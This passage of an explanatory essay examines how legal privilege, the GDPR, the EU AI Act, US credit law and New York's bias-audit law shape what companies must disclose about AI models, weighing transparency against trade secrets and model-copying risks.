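Capital One tried an arrangement that looked similar. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate breaches when it confirmed one in July 2019. Within days, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services, with Mandiant reporting to them. Capital One paid first from a retainer under the old contract and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. The report went to about 50 employees, four regulators and the company's accountant.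 In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, upheld an order to produce the report because Capital One had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one if no lawsuit had been likely.

After hackers exposed a client's confidential information, the law firm Clark Hill claimed to have copied Target's method. It said its usual security vendor had investigated for business purposes, while its lawyers had hired Duff & Phelps to help them give legal advice. In January 2021, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the Duff & Phelps report and found little sign of two separate investigations. The usual vendor's work seemed to stop two days after the attack began, just as Duff & Phelps started. Clark Hill had also shared the report, which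 included pages of advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that the firm had really wanted cybersecurity expertise and ordered it to hand over the report.

In July 2021, a court rejected a claim by Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, that legal privilege protected a report on a possible data breach. Rutter's had hired a law firm on the day it learned of the possible breach, and the law firm brought in the investigators Kroll the next day (McGuireWoods, 2021). But the stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to find out whether anyone had broken in and compromised data, according to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected*. The court decided that Rutter's had not yet expected a lawsuit. Other courts had protected such reports (Morrison Foerster, 2021), but McGuireWoods counts only a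 handful of companies that had succeeded.

A company has to investigate a breach whether or not anyone sues, because it needs to get the intruder out. Bias testing is less obviously a business necessity, which may be why Workday's privilege claim fared better. Yet a company that sells hiring software has many business reasons to check whether the software is fair, and as more laws require bias audits, companies will find it harder to argue that a test was mainly for legal advice. The evidence was also different in the breach cases, where contracts, payments and lists of recipients contradicted the companies' claims. Judge Beeler relied on what Workday told her about its tests, including a detailed declaration from one of its in-house lawyers. Another company's privilege claim over its bias tests could fail as the breach claims did if a judge found that its engineers had been using the results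 all along.

The two-track method also works differently for AI. Both of Target's teams examined the same breach, whereas Eichen and colleagues suggest that the business tests cover performance and the legal tests cover matters such as discrimination. If a company follows that division strictly, only the legal team measures bias, and the company's opponents get nothing equivalent to Target's ordinary investigation. A judge could also reason, as in *Clark Hill*, that the only bias test must have served the business too. A company that wants the protection Target got would be safer running an ordinary bias test as well, though that test may come out in court.

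Courts have also rejected privilege claims for other AI records. In *AI Governance*, Favro contrasts *Mobley* with two such cases, one in which a criminal defendant had generated 31 documents with the chatbot Claude, and a copyright case against OpenAI involving a spreadsheet of prompts and answers. According to Favro, Workday differed because its lawyers actively shaped the technical work.

### Who benefits from privileged testing

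The argument for privilege is that without it, companies may test less or write vaguer reports. Capital One made a version of this argument, warning that the order against it would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on call. The judge answered that a company could still protect legal work by using a different vendor, team or set of tasks. HR Law Watch (2026) gives employers similar advice about bias audits, and calls the risk of having to disclose such analysis significant and often overlooked.

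That argument assumes companies will fix what they find, but the privilege rules make fixing harder. Engineers have to know about a flaw to repair it, but the more people receive a report and the more repair advice it contains, the more it looks like the business document in *Clark Hill*. Workday succeeded partly because it limited who saw its tests. Lawyers can tell engineers to change the model without showing them the evidence, but the engineers will probably do a worse job.

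Secrecy mostly hurts the people harmed by a model. A rejected applicant usually sees one decision and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern, even though the vendor may have tested for one. The vendor's customers are in a similar position. Strydom, who writes for employers in New Zealand, advises them not to rely on a vendor's tests to defend their hiring, and CDF Labor Law suggests negotiating for the results in the contract. A vendor that agrees to share them may put its privilege at risk.

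The privilege rules also discourage companies from sharing bad test results with regulators. Workday won partly because it had not given its test data to a regulator, so a company that volunteers bad results is worse off in court than one that says nothing. Congress or the courts could remove this disadvantage by letting a company show privileged material to a regulator without waiving the privilege against everyone else. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to allow this in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) and left any such rule to Congress.

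Privilege also lets a company decide whether to disclose a test after seeing the results. If the test finds no bias, the company can waive privilege and use the test in its defence, provided it hands over the underlying data. Otherwise, it can keep the test secret. The incentive argument justifies some protection for honest legal advice, but it doesn't justify letting companies hide the only measurement of a harm. Requiring companies to run an unprivileged bias test alongside the privileged one would give applicants results they could use while keeping the lawyers' advice confidential.

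## Who is entitled to information about a model

Burt advises companies to weigh how much information to share, which treats disclosure largely as their choice. For loans, jobs and other decisions about people, legislators have removed part of that choice and limited what each party can see. For example, a European data protection authority can demand a lender's scoring formula, while a refused applicant gets only a plain account of how the lender used their data.

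### The European right to an explanation

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation gives as an example the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument about what this information must include.

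An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the administrative court in Vienna, this information suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of what the assessment had found. The agency claimed that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything more.

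The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK should receive. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to hand over a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. Anyone with all of this information could have rebuilt the scoring system.

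The Court of Justice required less. It held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that the agency might satisfy the law by telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

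That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, but the ruling doesn't require a lender to describe the acceptable application closest to the refused one, which would be the most useful for copying a model. Telling the applicant that a debt of $9,000 would have been low enough may well satisfy the Court.

If a company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy, so companies have some protection against copying.

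The arrangement is less satisfactory for the applicant, who may need an official to check whether the explanation is true. It can also be slow. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it because, in its view, the agency had already told her enough. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the national court still had to decide the case in line with that ruling, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

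### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Article 13 requires the company that supplies such a system to make it clear enough for its business customers to interpret the results. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the business that used the system to make a decision about them. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even if a human was involved in the decision. A bank therefore couldn't avoid giving an explanation by having an employee sign off on the model's refusals, as it might try to do under the GDPR. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep companies' confidential information secret.

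The confidentiality rule in Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to *Article 113* of the amended Act, but the EU has postponed Article 13 until December 2, 2027 for systems such as lending models. It made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the new date.

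The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before then.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in service on the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A private bank that launched a lending model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid these duties indefinitely, but the GDPR would still require it to explain fully automated refusals.

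Regulators can see far more than applicants can. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can bring in outside experts and fine companies that give it incorrect information. National bodies that enforce discrimination law can get documents through the authorities that supervise AI products. But when the AI Office publishes a decision against a company, it must take account of the company's interest in confidentiality.

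### Credit refusals in the United States

US law has a narrower rule that is much older than the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant credit has to give the main specific reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, told lenders that using a complex model doesn't excuse them from giving these reasons. That was only guidance, but the duty comes from the statute.

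The bank's feature attribution gave −20 for existing debt and −10 for a short credit history. The bank could name these two reasons and leave out the numbers. An attacker, or anyone who stole the letter to find out about the applicant's finances, would learn much less from this than from exact SHAP values. But the applicant wouldn't learn how much debt to pay off.

### New York's published audits

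Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tools.

The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The bank in the earlier example approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Local Law 144 doesn't cover lending, but the calculation is the same. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment cases. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a ratio of 0.5. A rejected applicant could then use that figure in a lawsuit under federal law.

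Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports.

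These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

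The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

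*Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may be telling employers that breaking the law is safer than publishing evidence against themselves. Employers have an incentive to break it, since the maximum fine is $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, a discrimination case can cost much more, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published bad results. But the researchers had no direct evidence of such legal advice, and they say their data can't prove that employers are hiding bad audits, though the auditors' accounts make this plausible. Those accounts are some of the best evidence for Burt's view that disclosure creates legal risk.

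Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. The city relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to aiauditsusa.pages.dev, a website on bias audits.

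California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the original for five years. It also generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, so readers know that something is missing, which job applicants in New York usually don't.

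### Does secrecy protect a model?

Laws that protect companies' secrets rest on the assumption that secrecy has value, but computer security researchers have long been sceptical of secrecy as a defence. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park trace this scepticism to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system.

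Hall, Mundahl and Park accept that hiding a system can make attacks harder, because the attacker first has to work out what the system does. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, since it gives designers a false sense of safety and keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaws. In software, researchers usually report a flaw to the developer privately and publish it after a delay, which gives the developer time to fix it. Many companies pay for such reports, but AI companies' terms of service often forbid or discourage the testing that would produce them. The attacks that copied models well without any explanations are another reason not to rely on secrecy.

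The best reply is that software is easier to repair than a model. A developer can often patch a flaw after someone discloses it, but nobody can recall leaked training data or a copied model. If an attacker extracts a patient's record from a hospital's model, the hospital can retrain the model, but the attacker still has the record. Kerckhoffs could recommend an open design because a cipher has a separate key, which its users keep secret and can replace. A trained model has no such separation, because its weights determine how it works and may also contain traces of people's records.

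Hall, Mundahl and Park acknowledge much of this. They write that training data is inseparable from a model's behaviour, and that publishing even some of the weights can expose it. Their case study, on attempts to make personal data anonymous, supports both sides. AOL and Netflix published data about their users, and researchers then showed they could identify people in it. The discovery made organisations more careful, and research on the problem produced better methods, including differential privacy. Openness about methods therefore helped the field, but the users whose data was already public could not get their privacy back.

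This is a good reason to treat the training data and the model itself differently from information about how the model works and how well it performs. The bank can publish the model's error rates and the types of data it uses without giving anyone a borrower's file.

Disclosure can also make a model easier to game, and Hall, Mundahl and Park see no good parallel to this in security. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has replied that in a well-designed system, people who try to game the score end up doing what the system is meant to encourage. For example, a borrower who clears an overdraft to raise their credit score also becomes a safer borrower. Her argument holds for many lending models but not for fraud detection, where a thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

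### Explanations in place of disclosure

An explanation can also help a company keep its model secret, because the company produces it and decides what goes into it. If courts and regulators accept the explanation as transparency, the company never has to let anyone examine the model. The European Central Bank similarly argued that transparency about its decisions also meant presenting information in a form the public could understand, while it resisted giving access to the raw material.

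CK's case shows the danger, because she received an explanation that appeared to contradict the agency's real assessment. The Court's ruling reduces the risk by requiring companies to describe what they actually did, and by letting officials see evidence that a company claims is secret. But an applicant who gets a false explanation that sounds reasonable may never complain, and then no official will compare the explanation with the model.

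An accurate explanation of one decision can't show a pattern across many. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and some lost their children to foster care. An accurate explanation might have helped a family contest its own case, but only someone who compared many cases could have found the discrimination.

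Few applicants could understand a fully disclosed model, but journalists, researchers and regulators could examine it for them. The objection is therefore strongest against a company or law that offers explanations to individuals but does not give independent experts access to the model.

Some developers of language models have made a similar substitution. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of these steps instead of the full text. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and its own plans for monitoring the text. Competitors could have trained their own models on the full reasoning. The summary makes that harder, but users can't check it against the original.

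### One refused loan

The different audiences for the bank's refusal need different information, and each disclosure has its own main risk.

| Audience | What they need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The main reasons and a change that would have led to approval | Someone else gets the letter and learns about the applicant's finances |
| Independent auditor | Records of many decisions, or freedom to query the model | Someone copies the model or leaks borrowers' records |
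| Regulator | The model, its training data and the bank's test results | A breach exposes all of it, or the bank loses legal privilege |
| Public | Approval and error rates for each group, and how the auditor measured them | Rejected applicants use the figures in lawsuits |

The auditor is a greater security risk than the applicant, because testing a model for bias can take thousands of queries, which can be enough to copy it. The bank can reduce this risk by having the auditor work on the bank's computers and take away only the results. This is harder when a vendor owns the model. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically can't directly access a hiring vendor's software or training data.

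The regulator needs the most information because it has to check whether the bank's explanations match what the model does. The public doesn't need the model or the borrowers' records, so publishing the summary creates little security risk. The legal risk is greater, and the bank will want to publish only if the figures look good. A law that lets the bank decide whether it has to publish, as New York's in effect lets employers do, will probably produce mostly flattering audits.
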